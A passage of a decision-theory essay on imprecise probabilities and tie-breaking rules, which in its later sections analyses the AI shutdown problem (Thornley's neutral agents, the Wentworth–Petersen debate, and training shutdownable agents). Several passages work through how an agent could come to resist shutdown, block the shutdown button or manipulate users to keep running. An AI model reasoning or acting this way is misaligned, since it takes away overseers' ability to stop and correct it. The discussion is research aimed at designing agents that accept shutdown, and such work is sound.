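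Rules that permit several options have a milder result. Molinari explains that an agent that may take any maximal option is allowed to pay a small amount to avoid the evidence, but doesn't have to. Bradley and Steele showed that a sequential version of this rule also always permits the agent to accept free evidence. Molinari proposes that agents with imprecise probabilities value evidence in a different sense, by treating their better-informed selves as experts. That may answer a philosophical worry about whether such agents respect evidence, but it doesn't undo the $4 loss.

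Under a planning rule, the agent can decide in advance to look at the coin and then take the bet whatever it sees. This plan is worth $5 under every probability function in the agent's set, $4 more than paying not to look, and taking the bet is still permitted after the agent has looked. An agent that carries out the plan loses nothing, although in this case it also does exactly what a precise Bayesian might do.

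Paying not to look is stronger evidence that no single prior fits an agent's choices than refusing both of Elga's bets, because an observer needs to observe the agent only once. Whatever its prior, the agent could have looked for free, ignored what it saw, and made the same bet with $4 more. The observer needs to know that the agent cares only about money, since someone who prefers not to know may pay not to look and still maximize expected utility.

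## Matching the behavior with an unusual utility function

Critics could give an agent other unusual values besides a dislike of information. If they can change what the agent values as well as what it believes, they can explain many choices that they could not explain by changing the prior alone. How many they can explain depends on which utility functions they allow. They might allow only functions of final wealth, or count gains and losses from the agent's current position, or attach value to the agent's own actions.

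### Utility over final wealth

A utility function is concave if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Concavity easily explains why the best-worst-case agent took a sure $4 over a $10 bet on H or against it. If utility is the square root of the gain, the $4 has a utility of 2, while either bet has an expected utility of about 1.58 for a precise Bayesian with P(H) = 0.5. A Bayesian with this utility function would prefer the $4 to either bet for any P(H) from about 0.37 to 0.63.

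Concavity also helps the critic with Elga's pair of bets, each of which wins $15 or loses $10, and which together guarantee $5. Suppose a precise Bayesian with P(H) = 0.5 assigns utility −exp(−x/20) to a change of x dollars in wealth. Taking neither bet then has utility −1, taking either bet alone has an expected utility of about −1.06, and taking both has a utility of about −0.78. This Bayesian takes both bets when it expects both, refuses either one on its own, and would refuse B if it had already refused A. The best-worst-case agent has the same plan. With linear utility, the plan was permitted only at P(H) = 0.4, and the critic also needed a tie-breaker.

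The agent that declines when undecided is harder to match with a Bayesian, because it refuses both bets. Taking both bets gains $5 whether or not H is true, so if utility increases with money, taking both is better than refusing both under every prior. A Bayesian with such a utility function who foresees both offers and learns nothing in between will never refuse both. Elga notes that he could adapt his examples to other utility scales. A Bayesian who overlooked the second offer might refuse both, but the critic's match would then depend on that Bayesian's poor foresight.

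Concavity also gives the wrong results when the stakes change. An agent with the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 that declines by default turns down a bet that loses $10 or wins $23, whether the bet is on H or against it, because its lowest expected value is −$0.10. The agent accepts a bet on either side that loses $100 or wins $240, because its lowest expected value is $2.

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, explains why concave utility can't produce this pattern. Suppose an expected utility maximizer turns down a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11 at every level of wealth. The next 11 dollars must then be worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much per dollar as the last 10. Repeating this step at higher levels of wealth shows that the value of further dollars shrinks so fast that the person must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain any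 sum, however large.

Changing the prior doesn't help the critic. Either H or not-H has a probability of at least one half, and refusing the small bet on that side requires a utility function this concave. The critic's Bayesian must then refuse the $100 bet on the other side, a bet the original agent accepts.

The mismatch is just as clear if the agent can buy fractions of a ticket. Rabin cites Kenneth Arrow's result that an expected utility maximizer with a differentiable utility function (one without sharp corners) always wants a small enough share of any bet with a positive expected value. With P(H) = 0.5, such an agent would buy at least a small fraction of a ticket that pays $1 if H, at a price of $0.49 per full ticket.

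In *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, Dow and Werlang contrast this standard investor, who stays out of the market at exactly one price, with an uncertainty-averse investor who stays out over a range of prices. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009) explain in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* that the range runs from the asset's lowest expected value to its highest. For the $1 ticket, the range is $0.30 to $0.70, whether the agent declines by default or follows the best-worst-case rule.

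A utility function with a sharp corner at the agent's present wealth could also keep a precise Bayesian out of the market. But once the agent had won or lost $20, the corner would no longer be at the agent's current wealth, so it would no longer have this effect.

### Gains and losses from the status quo

The critic can fix this by letting the corner move with the agent's wealth. Rabin favors a similar explanation of why people refuse small bets. He thinks they weigh losses relative to the status quo more heavily than equal gains. Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this loss aversion.

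Consider a precise Bayesian with P(H) = 0.5 who values a gain of x dollars at x and a loss of x dollars at −(7/3)x. If it buys a $1 ticket on H at price t, it gains 1 − t if H is true and loses t otherwise. Buying is worthwhile if

0.5(1 − t) − 0.5(7/3)t ≥ 0,

which means t is at most $0.30. If it sells the ticket, it gains t if H is false and loses 1 − t if H is true. Selling is worthwhile if

0.5t − 0.5(7/3)(1 − t) ≥ 0,

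which means t is at least $0.70. Apart from ties at those two prices, the agent with the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 does exactly the same if it declines by default.

The match holds at any stakes. The imprecise agent accepts a bet that wins a or loses b when 0.3a exceeds 0.7b, and the loss-averse agent accepts when 0.5a exceeds 0.5(7/3)b, so both require a to be more than 7/3 times b. Many people are about this cautious. Rabin discusses a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who turned down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $200, as this loss-averse agent would.

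Any other interval that excludes 0 and 1 also has a match. The prior's odds are the geometric average of the odds at the interval's endpoints, as in Steele's proposal, and the weight on losses is the square root of the ratio of the upper odds to the lower odds. For an interval from 0.6 to 0.9, the prior is about 0.79 and the weight about 2.45. The match can also hold after the agent learns something. If a report triples the odds at both endpoints, their ratio is unchanged, so the weight stays the same while the prior changes as conditionalization requires.

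This agent's response to Elga's two bets depends on how it counts gains and losses. If it adds up the results of the bets first, it finds a sure gain of $5 and takes both. If it values each bet separately, each is worth about −$4.17, so it refuses both, just like the agent that declines by default. Rabin notes that people tend to assess risky choices in isolation. But if the agent does this, its utility no longer increases with its total money, since it prefers gaining nothing to gaining a certain $5.

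A different mismatch arises if the loss-averse agent adds up the results of its bets. Suppose a package contains 100 bets on 100 unrelated propositions, each of which loses $100 or wins $200. A precise Bayesian who gives each proposition an independent probability of 0.5 expects to gain $5,000. According to Rabin, the chance of losing money overall is 1 in 2,300, so a loss-averse agent with these probabilities accepts the package if it adds up the results. If the credal set allows all the probabilities to be 0.3, the package can have an expected value of −$1,000, and the imprecise agent declines.

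### The fair coin and Ellsberg's urns

A simpler test uses a second coin that everyone knows is fair. Every function in the credal set assigns heads on this coin a probability of 0.5, so the imprecise agent values a $1 ticket on heads at exactly $0.50. The loss-averse agent also assigns heads a probability of 0.5, but it treats this ticket like the one on H and won't pay more than $0.30 for it. At $0.40, the imprecise agent buys the ticket on the fair coin and declines the one on H, while the loss-averse agent declines both.

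The critic might give losses a weight of 7/3 for bets on H and a weight of 1 for bets on the fair coin, but the first weight would have to fall as evidence about the untested coin accumulated. Suppose the starting estimate of each function in the credal set counts as much as ten tosses. After ten real tosses with five heads, the function that began at 0.3 moves to (3 + 5)/20 = 0.4, and the one that began at 0.7 moves to 0.6. The matching weight falls from 7/3 to 1.5. After 90 tosses with 45 heads, the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.52 and the weight is about 1.08. There is no reason for a dislike of losing money to fade as the agent sees more tosses, so the weight is really a measure of the interval's width.

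Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) compared known and unknown odds without using prices. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and another holds exactly 50 of each. A person wins $100 by guessing the color of the ball drawn. Most people don't care which color they bet on in either urn, but they would rather draw from the urn with known contents, whichever color they bet on.

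Neither utility over final wealth nor loss aversion can explain these choices. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so however much the person values the two results, the better bet is the one more likely to win. A precise Bayesian who preferred the known urn for both colors would have to think that red and black each had a probability below one half in the unknown urn, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. The best-worst-case rule recommends the known urn both times.

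A second experiment used a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People commonly prefer a bet on red to one on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first choice requires red to be more likely than black, and the second requires the reverse.

Ellsberg found that many careful people, including Savage himself, kept to such choices even after being shown which of Savage's axioms they were violating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later experiments suggesting that the pattern is less common than researchers usually assume. It also reports a rival explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging the odds. Neither point affects the arithmetic, which would hold even if only one agent chose this way.

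### An exact equivalence from economics

In one case, economists have proved that an agent that worries about many probability functions chooses exactly like a precise Bayesian with a more concave utility function. The agent has what Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent call multiplier preferences. It has a best guess q about the probabilities but doesn't fully trust it, so it values an option at

lowest over p of [E(u, p) + θR(p, q)].

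Here E(u, p) is the option's expected utility under the probability function p, and R(p, q) is the relative entropy, which measures how far p is from q. The positive number θ sets the penalty for moving away from q, so a higher θ means more trust in the best guess, q.

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, uses a known formula to show that this value equals

−θ ln E(exp(−u/θ), q).

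The agent therefore ranks options exactly as a precise Bayesian with the prior q and the utility function −exp(−u/θ) would. This holds for all options that pay a definite prize, rather than a lottery with known odds, in each state of the world.

Suppose q gives H a probability of 0.5, u is the number of dollars, and θ is 10. For a bet that pays $10 if H is true, the expected payoff plus the penalty is lowest when P(H) is about 0.27, where the expected payoff is $2.69 and the penalty is $1.11. The agent therefore values this bet at $3.80, and it values the same bet against H equally. It prefers a sure $4 to either bet, as does the precise Bayesian with the more concave utility function.

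Strzalecki distinguishes the two agents by adding lotteries with known odds. Suppose a fair coin toss pays $10 or nothing. The multiplier agent values the toss at its ordinary expected utility of $5, because changing the probability of H doesn't affect the toss, and so takes it over the $4. The precise Bayesian applies the concave function to every risk, values the toss at $3.80, and takes the $4. Only comparisons between bets with known odds and bets with unknown odds reveal the difference, because each agent maximizes expected utility within either category.

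Strzalecki's method for measuring θ relies on the same separation. The price a person puts on a bet with known odds shows how concave u is, and the lower price they put on a similar bet with unknown odds then shows θ. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) also first determines utility from lotteries with known odds. Critics who deny that any odds are truly known still face the test, since Strzalecki gives a second version in which both sources of uncertainty are subjective and the agent is more averse to one than to the other.

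This equivalence doesn't extend to credal sets. If the prize for H is $100, the multiplier agent values the bet at $6.93, while an agent that follows the best-worst-case rule on the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 values it at $30. That rule amounts to no penalty for probabilities inside the interval and an infinite penalty for those outside it. Strzalecki proves that relative entropy is the only measure of distance that makes an agent with a distance penalty equivalent to one with a single prior and a transformed utility function.

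Critics can let utility depend on chances as well as money, and so still explain why people prefer known odds. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances* (2016) argues that chances of something good can have diminishing marginal utility, and that this explains a common pattern in Ellsberg's experiments without giving up Bayesian decision theory. Suppose the utility of a chance c of winning is the square root of c. A coin with a known 0.5 chance of winning then has a utility of 0.707. A coin whose chance is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 has an average utility of only 0.692, so a precise Bayesian with this utility function prefers the known coin.

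An unusual utility function is a serious alternative to imprecise probabilities because the same function yields definite predictions about new bets. But using one means giving up the usual assumption that a 50 percent chance of a prize is worth half as much as the prize, and the critic still has to show that a single such function fits all of the agent's choices.

### Utility over actions and histories

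Critics who let utility depend on the agent's own actions can find a utility function that matches any policy. They give a history (a full record of what happened and what the agent did) a utility of 1 if every action followed the policy and 0 otherwise. Following the policy then has an expected utility of 1 under every prior, and departing from it has a lower expected utility under any prior that gives the departure a chance of occurring. This method works for the agent that refuses both of Elga's bets, the one that chooses in a cycle, and the one that pays $135 for a guaranteed $100.

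An unusual prior can also match the behavior. The agent might be certain that a hidden judge will pay it a fortune for following the policy and nothing otherwise. The earlier tests rule this out by stipulating that the agent knows what each bet pays.

If this kind of match were enough to show that the credal set does no work, it would show the same about every other part of every agent. If the midpoint rule replaced the default of declining, the new policy would also maximize some utility function, so the tie-breaker would do no work either. Yet the objection is that any safety benefit comes from the tie-breaker. The construction works with any prior, so the precise Bayesian's probabilities would also do no work. Someone could dismiss a robot's camera in the same way, because some utility function rewards exactly the movements the robot makes with its camera on. But if the robot turns left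 whenever there is an obstacle on the right, it can't do this without the camera, because it can't detect the obstacle.

The constructed function also predicts nothing. Critics who see the agent decline the $100 ticket at $40 can give that refusal a utility of 1, but this doesn't tell them how the agent would respond to any other offer. To fill in the function's next value, they have to watch the agent choose or work out its choice from its interval and tie-breaker. Joyce, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, similarly complains that strict behaviorism can't make sense of explaining a choice by the reasons for it.

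Critics may answer that they don't need to explain anything because safety depends only on behavior. That is partly fair, and a matching utility function does exist. But they advised designers to build a simpler agent. To act on this utility function in a new situation, the replacement must first work out what the original agent would do there. The only general method available is to apply the credal set and the tie-breaker, so the designers would still need both.

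It is sometimes reasonable to assign utility to actions themselves. Unlike Elga's Sally, someone might feel guilty about breaking plans, and that guilt would presumably affect their other choices too. A fixed bonus for declining also yields predictions, but a bonus large enough to explain refusing $10 bets is far too small to explain refusing $100 bets.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather limit the utility function than change the simple rule of maximizing expected utility. Schwarz acknowledges that this may be inconvenient for some purposes, such as modeling regret. Critics of imprecise probabilities could sensibly be required to state the utility function before they see the choices they want to match, and then keep it for new menus. Loss aversion meets this condition, which is why a fair coin could expose the mismatch. Defenders of imprecise probabilities also need some such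 limit, because if utility can depend on anything, they can't say that no expected utility maximizer would refuse both of Elga's bets.

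## The dispute over agents that accept being shut down

AI researchers have argued about the objection most directly when discussing shutdown. People may want to switch off an AI agent while it still has work to do, and an agent that expects to achieve more by running longer has a reason to stop them. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing that reason by giving the agent gaps in its preferences.

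### Gaps between short and long runs

Thornley uses "trajectory" to mean roughly the agent's whole life up to its shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, an agent that wants paperclips would rather make two than one before a noon shutdown. But it would have no preference between shutting down at noon with one paperclip and at midnight with a thousand.

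Thornley wants the agent to have no preference between shutting down and continuing to run, however much either option is improved. Exact ties wouldn't be enough, because the prospect of one more paperclip would give the agent a reason to keep running.

Thornley counts an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. This doesn't mean it would resist shutdown at random. A competent agent gives every possible shutdown time some probability whatever it does, so all its options are lotteries over the same shutdown times. For these lotteries, Thornley adds the condition that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, someone who doesn't mind which ice cream flavor a spinning wheel selects won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

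In Thornley's main example, resisting shutdown costs the agent one paperclip.

| Option | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance that shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% |

Allowing shutdown yields 1.2 paperclips on average and resisting yields 1.8, so an agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time, which Thornley calls neutrality. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting at either shutdown time, so this agent allows it.

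Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better if shutdown is early and the other is better if it is late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, under which the agent values an option X at

Σ u_l(X_l),

where u_l(X_l) is the expected utility of X given that shutdown comes after l steps, and the sum runs over all the possible values of l. The agent ignores how likely each shutdown time is. In the example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent can also invest. If it can earn $1 immediately, or else nothing before an early shutdown and $3 before a late one, the options score 2 and 3, so it chooses the investment.

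In exceptional cases, an agent might take its survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips later, which would raise the score for resisting to 10. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In Thornley's example, the feeble attempt raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10 percent to only 10.01 percent.

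### What carries over to credal sets

In Thornley's proposal, the gaps are in the agent's preferences rather than its beliefs, so the agent may have an exact probability for everything, including when people will shut it down. The agent that bets on the coin ranks every sum of money, and its gaps come entirely from its probability interval for H.

Let H be the proposition that people will be better off if the agent keeps running, and suppose that blocking the shutdown button has the same payoffs as the $10 bet. If the agent's probability for H is the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, it is undecided, and a suitable default rule makes it leave the button alone. The agent blocks the button if new evidence moves the whole interval above 0.5, or if something adds more than $4 to the value of blocking. Neither change would give Thornley's agent a reason to block the button.

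The condition about paying doesn't follow from a credal set either. Suppose a fair coin will determine whether the button gets blocked, and the agent can pay $0.10 to raise the chance of blocking from 50 to 90 percent. Blocking is worth between −$4 and +$4, so raising its chance by 40 percentage points is worth between −$1.60 and +$1.60. The unanimity ranking rules out paying only if the price exceeds $1.60. At $0.10 the agent is undecided, so it refuses only because of its default rule.

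Thornley's agent also needs more than preferential gaps to accept shutdown. Another agent could share all its preferences between trajectories of equal length and still resist shutdown in the paperclip example because it valued late shutdowns far above early ones, though it would allow shutdown if it valued early ones more. Thornley's agent refuses to give anything up to shift probability between early and late shutdown. That refusal settles the choice, much as a tie-breaker would, and the gaps determine where it applies.

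### Commitments that close the gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell objected in 2023 that an agent with gaps in its preferences will follow dominated plans unless it commits itself in ways that fill them. In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth compares such an agent to a committee of subagents, each with its own ranking, who could gain by trading favors. He expects the agent to commit itself to acting as they would, though he says he has never worked through the math.

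Elga's two bets illustrate the argument. Suppose a bookmaker will toss a fair coin to decide whether to offer the agent bet A or bet B, but not both. An agent that declines when undecided will refuse either one. But before the toss, a plan to take whichever bet is offered has an expected value of $2.50 at every value of P(H), because each bet has an even chance of being offered and the two together guarantee $5. The unanimity ranking therefore puts this plan above refusing both. If the agent commits to the plan, it will take a bet it would otherwise have refused, just as a precise Bayesian with P(H) = 0.5 would take either bet.

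A similar commitment could undermine Thornley's proposal. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face either of two situations. In the first, people will shut it down at noon after it makes 1 paperclip, but if it blocks the shutdown button, it can run until midnight and make 10. In the second, it will run until midnight and make 3, but if it presses the button itself, it can stop at noon with 2. If it interferes in both situations, the two shutdown times remain equally likely, but it makes 2 paperclips instead of 1 when shutdown is at noon, and 10 instead of 3 when shutdown is at midnight. A neutral agent that chooses its plan before it knows which situation it is in will therefore prefer to interfere, which means resisting shutdown half the time.

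Thornley's published reply concerns a different danger, the money pump. This is a series of trades in which an agent with gaps in its preferences swaps A for B and then B for A−, a slightly worse version of A. The agent ends up with something worse than it started with, although neither trade went against its preferences. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices matter in this way, but Thornley only needs an agent that can do it. This seems a good answer to the money pump, but it doesn't rule out the commitment to interfere, because an agent that sticks to its plans can stick to that one too.

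The two sides also disagree about whether the complete class theorem applies. Critics cite it to show that an agent that avoids dominated policies must act like an expected utility maximizer, and defenders reply that the theorem assumes complete preferences. The defenders are right about Thornley's agent, because the proof starts by assigning each policy a numerical payoff in every state, and that agent has no common scale on which to value noon and midnight trajectories. An agent that values money and has a credal set can assign those payoffs, however wide its probability interval is, so the theorem applies to it, although it gives a prior for only one menu at a time.

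### Petersen's rule

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* aims to refute the claim that gaps in an agent's preferences lead to dominated plans. Under its proposed rule, the agent starts with the plans its preferences currently permit, rules out any that was earlier worse than another of them, and picks any one of the rest. In the money pump, an agent that has swapped A for B must keep B rather than swap it for A−, because A− is worse than the A it gave up. Keeping B doesn't go against its preferences, since it has no preference between B and A−.

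Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a dominated plan, even when it is uncertain about events. The proofs cover agents that reconsider their plans at every step and agents that work backward from their later choices.

The proofs assume exact beliefs, but the central idea extends to credal sets. Suppose an agent starts with a maximal plan and then learns E. If another continuation were now better by every function in its updated set, then planning to switch to it after E would have made the whole plan better by every function at the start, provided that each function gave E a positive probability. The original plan would then not have been maximal. So the agent can carry out any maximal plan without ever choosing a continuation that the unanimity ranking places below another.

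Petersen also asks whether an agent's choices gradually complete its preferences, a process AI researchers call trammelling. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent foresees the choices it may face, because it is then just carrying out a plan it was free to pick. It can happen when the agent gets options it didn't foresee. Suppose the agent passes up A+ for B and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap B for A. It has no preference between A and B, but it must refuse because A is worse than the A+ it passed up.

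This effect has a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. If its preferences are transitive, the agent always remains free to choose between at least as many options as there are classes. For Thornley's agent, each class contains the trajectories of one length, so the agent remains free to choose between the best short trajectory and the best long one.

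This bound doesn't apply to agents with credal sets, because their options don't sort into such classes. The agent can compare the $10 bet with a sure $5, which is better at every P(H) from 0.3 to 0.7. It can also compare the sure $5 with declining. All three options would therefore have to be in one class, but the agent can't compare the bet with declining.

### What the agent actually chooses

Wentworth replied that whether a choice was mandatory or merely "actually chosen" doesn't matter for shutdown. On his reading, Petersen's agent picks one of the permitted plans when someone turns it on, and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan. If the plan is to keep the shutdown button unpressed, the agent will stop its operators from pressing it.

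Petersen answered that it matters which plans are permitted at the start, because this shows whether the agent minds shifting probability from one shutdown time to another. Petersen also agreed that having several permitted plans isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and that Thornley's other conditions are also needed.

Wentworth then restated the problem in terms of revealed preferences, those an observer could infer from the agent's behavior. Designers want an agent that never spends resources to get the shutdown button pressed or to keep it unpressed, but does spend them to get better results in either case. An ordinary expected utility maximizer can't behave this way, so Wentworth asked whether Petersen's agent would still have a gap in its revealed preferences after committing to a plan. Petersen saw no sign that the rule would remove the gap, but had not yet worked out how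 an agent would behave under both the rule and Thornley's conditions.

Another commenter showed why this matters by suggesting a tie-breaker in which the agent's starting point settles the choice. Suppose an agent can swap A for B and then B for A+. If it starts with A, it makes both swaps and gets A+, but if it starts with B, it stays there. Petersen's rule permits both results. Now suppose the button stays unpressed in A and A+, and someone presses it in B. An agent that starts with the button unpressed will aim for the best unpressed outcome it can foresee, and will protect the button if that helps.

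The commenter seems right. This agent never follows a dominated plan and still has gaps in its preferences, but neither property makes it accept shutdown. Thornley's neutrality would forbid it to give up anything to protect the button, but Petersen's rule doesn't include neutrality.

### Whether to build the complete agent

One participant asked for an example of choices that no agent with complete preferences would make. In Petersen's example, an agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between an A option and a B option. From a menu of A+, A and B, it may pick A+ or B. A model on which A+ and B are exactly tied predicts this correctly. But if the next menu is A+, B and B+, that model predicts B+ for certain, because B+ is better than B and B is tied with A+. The agent may still pick A+. A model with gaps in preference instead of ties makes the right prediction for both menus.

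The participant accepted this as a reason to use gaps for predicting an agent's choices, but still thought designers should build an agent with complete preferences.

With a fixed tie-breaker, the answer depends on which one the designer chooses. Suppose it always favors A options over B options. The agent then picks A+ from both menus, and the complete ranking A+, A, B+, B fits all its choices. Petersen's example rules out an exact tie between A+ and B, but not this ranking. The critic is therefore right about this tie-breaker, and about any other that puts the options in a single fixed order consistent with the agent's preferences. If the A options again leave the button unpressed, the matching agent cares most about keeping the button unpressed, so the match is a warning to designers and does not give them a safe replacement.

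No single ranking of outcomes fits the choices of the agent that uses its starting point to break ties. It ends with A+ in one case and B in the other, although it could have reached A, A+ or B in both. Petersen's side is right about this agent, but this agent is also the one that protects the shutdown button.

No useful precise Bayesian makes the same choices as Thornley's neutral agent if the Bayesian knows that its actions affect shutdown and cares only about what it produces and when it shuts down. This holds even though the gaps in the neutral agent's preferences seem not to affect its choices in deployment. Thornley notes that the agent's preferences are complete in deployment, because it then chooses only between lotteries over the same shutdown times.

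If such a Bayesian valued some midnight trajectory even slightly more than some noon trajectory, it would accept a small enough loss to make the midnight one more likely. To refuse all such trades in either direction, it would have to value every noon trajectory exactly as much as every midnight one. A noon trajectory with one paperclip and a noon trajectory with two would then both be worth the same as any midnight trajectory, and therefore the same as each other, so the Bayesian would not care how many paperclips it made.

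One option for the critic is a utility function that directly penalizes resisting shutdown. Thornley thinks this aversion is hard to train, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating a user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't.

Thornley says that neutral agents act like expected utility maximizers that are certain they can't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. A Bayesian with that odd prior would therefore match a neutral agent's choices, but it would hold a false belief that no evidence could correct. If asked whether cutting a wire would disable the shutdown button, it would give the wrong answer, while a neutral agent could answer correctly. The two are therefore not equivalent if reports count as part of what an agent does. Designers could still try to confine the false belief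 to the part of the system that selects actions, but that would amount to building a neutral agent.

### Uncertainty about what people want

Benavoli and colleagues study shutdown using a game in which a machine can act, do nothing, or defer to a person whose preferences it must learn. They prove that a machine serving a fully rational person always stays under that person's supervision. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the machine stays under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what the person wants.

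This is an argument against machines that rely on a single best guess about human preferences. A precise Bayesian doesn't rely on one, since it can spread its probability over many possible utility functions. So the result requires uncertainty, but not a credal set.

The gaps they consider necessary are in human preferences. Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that people forced to choose between answers they can't compare will appear less than fully rational to the machine, because they may choose differently the next time. A machine that adopts human preferences may inherit the gaps, and it then needs a tie-breaker. But its willingness to shut down still depends on the shutdown instruction having lexical priority.

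A precise Bayesian might also accept shutdown because it treats the request as evidence. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a request from people is evidence that something may go badly wrong if the agent continues. Suppose a Bayesian gives a probability of 0.6 to H, the proposition that people will be better off if it keeps running. With the payoffs of the $10 bet, blocking the button is worth $2. If people are three times as likely to ask for shutdown when H is false, a request lowers the probability of H to one third, and blocking is then worth about −$3.33. This Bayesian accepts shutdown without any gaps, but only because it cares about people's welfare and takes their requests seriously, and Thornley designed neutrality for agents that might do neither.

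### Agents trained to be neutral

Researchers have begun training agents to meet Thornley's condition by giving them less reward if they repeatedly choose trajectories of the same length. The agents can't observe or remember their earlier choices, so they can't alternate between lengths and have to learn to choose at random. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) used this method on simple agents that move around a grid. They found that the agents learned to choose randomly between lengths and to pursue their goals well within each length.

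*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to deep reinforcement learning agents and language models. According to its online summary, the language models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers tested how well the training carried over to new tasks.

Thorstad explains the two scores that the researchers use. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths:

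Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l).

With two possible run lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run 90 percent of the time scores about 0.47. To measure usefulness, researchers divide the number of coins the agent is expected to collect in a run of each length by the most it could expect to collect in that time. They then average these fractions, weighting each by how often the agent chooses that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores in the grid worlds.

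These scores don't measure how an agent with a deterministic tie-breaker would behave, because the training rewards random choice. They also don't count what an agent loses by choosing a short run. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. If an agent can collect only one coin in the short run, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins instead of 2, yet both agents get the highest possible usefulness score. The loss grows without limit as the longer run offers more coins.

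Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes, reasoning that they will be better off not having paid whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case, in which someone refuses to pay to have their car protected, and replies that the neutral agent isn't making this mistake because it doesn't prefer longer runs to shorter ones. That is a fair defense of the agent's reasoning, but the agent's users may well prefer longer runs, and the lost coins would leave them worse off. They would lose the same coins with a precise Bayesian agent that was certain it couldn't affect shutdown, so Thorstad's criticism applies to neutrality however designers produce it.

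## Whether the tie-breaker alone makes the agent safer

The fact that two agents behave the same way doesn't show which part of either agent produces the behavior. Critics infer from such matches that any safety benefit of imprecise probabilities must come from the tie-breaker. The $20 ticket example tested that inference by changing only the interval. A fuller test changes the interval and the tie-breaker in turn, keeping the other fixed each time.

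### Changing one part at a time

Suppose an agent can take a bet that wins s dollars if H is true and loses s dollars if it is false. If P(H) = p, the bet's expected value is s(2p − 1) dollars, so as p ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value ranges from −0.4s to +0.4s. The agent is therefore undecided about the bet at any stake, whether ten cents or a million dollars. Its default may be to decline or to accept.

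| Beliefs about H | Default: decline | Default: accept |
|---|---|---|
| P(H) from 0.3 to 0.7 | Declines at every stake | Accepts at every stake |
| P(H) = 0.55 | Accepts at every stake | Accepts at every stake |
| P(H) = 0.45 | Declines at every stake | Declines at every stake |

In the top row, changing the default reverses the choice, as critics would expect. But in the column for the declining default, replacing the interval with 0.55 also reverses it. With P(H) = 0.55 the bet is worth 0.1s, so the agent accepts it without using the default, and no tie-breaker, however cautious, could make it decline.

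The credal set determines when the tie-breaker applies, and the tie-breaker then determines which option the agent chooses. The agent's caution depends on the two jointly, so it can't be divided into a share from each.

As the bottom row shows, a single prior of 0.45 produces the same refusals, but an agent with that prior accepts the mirror-image bet, which wins s if H is false. The imprecise agent that declines by default refuses both bets. An agent with a prior of exactly 0.5 and the same default also refuses both, but only because it is indifferent, so an extra cent would make it accept. The imprecise agent would need more than an extra 0.4s, which is $400,000 on a million-dollar bet.

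### A precise agent with a margin

A better reply for critics is to give the agent a single prior and let it act only when it expects to gain more than some margin. Companies do something similar when they fund only projects they expect to earn a minimum rate of return.

A fixed margin, like a fixed bonus for declining, is too small for large bets. With P(H) = 0.55 and a margin of $5, the agent expects to gain 0.1s on a stake of s, so it declines stakes up to $50 and accepts anything higher.

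A margin that grows with the stake avoids this. If the agent requires an expected gain of more than 0.4s, it declines the bet on H at every stake, as the imprecise agent does. With P(H) = 0.5 instead of 0.55, it also matches the imprecise agent when someone adds a sweetener to the bet on H or to the same-stake bet against H, because both agents then require a sweetener of more than 0.4s.

The two agents' choices no longer match when the odds are known. Suppose the bet is on drawing a red ball from an urn that everyone knows holds 65 red balls out of 100. Every function in the credal set gives red a probability of 0.65, so the bet is worth 0.3s and the imprecise agent takes it. The margin agent refuses, since 0.3s is less than 0.4s. If it refused a hundred such bets at $10 each, it would give up an expected $300.

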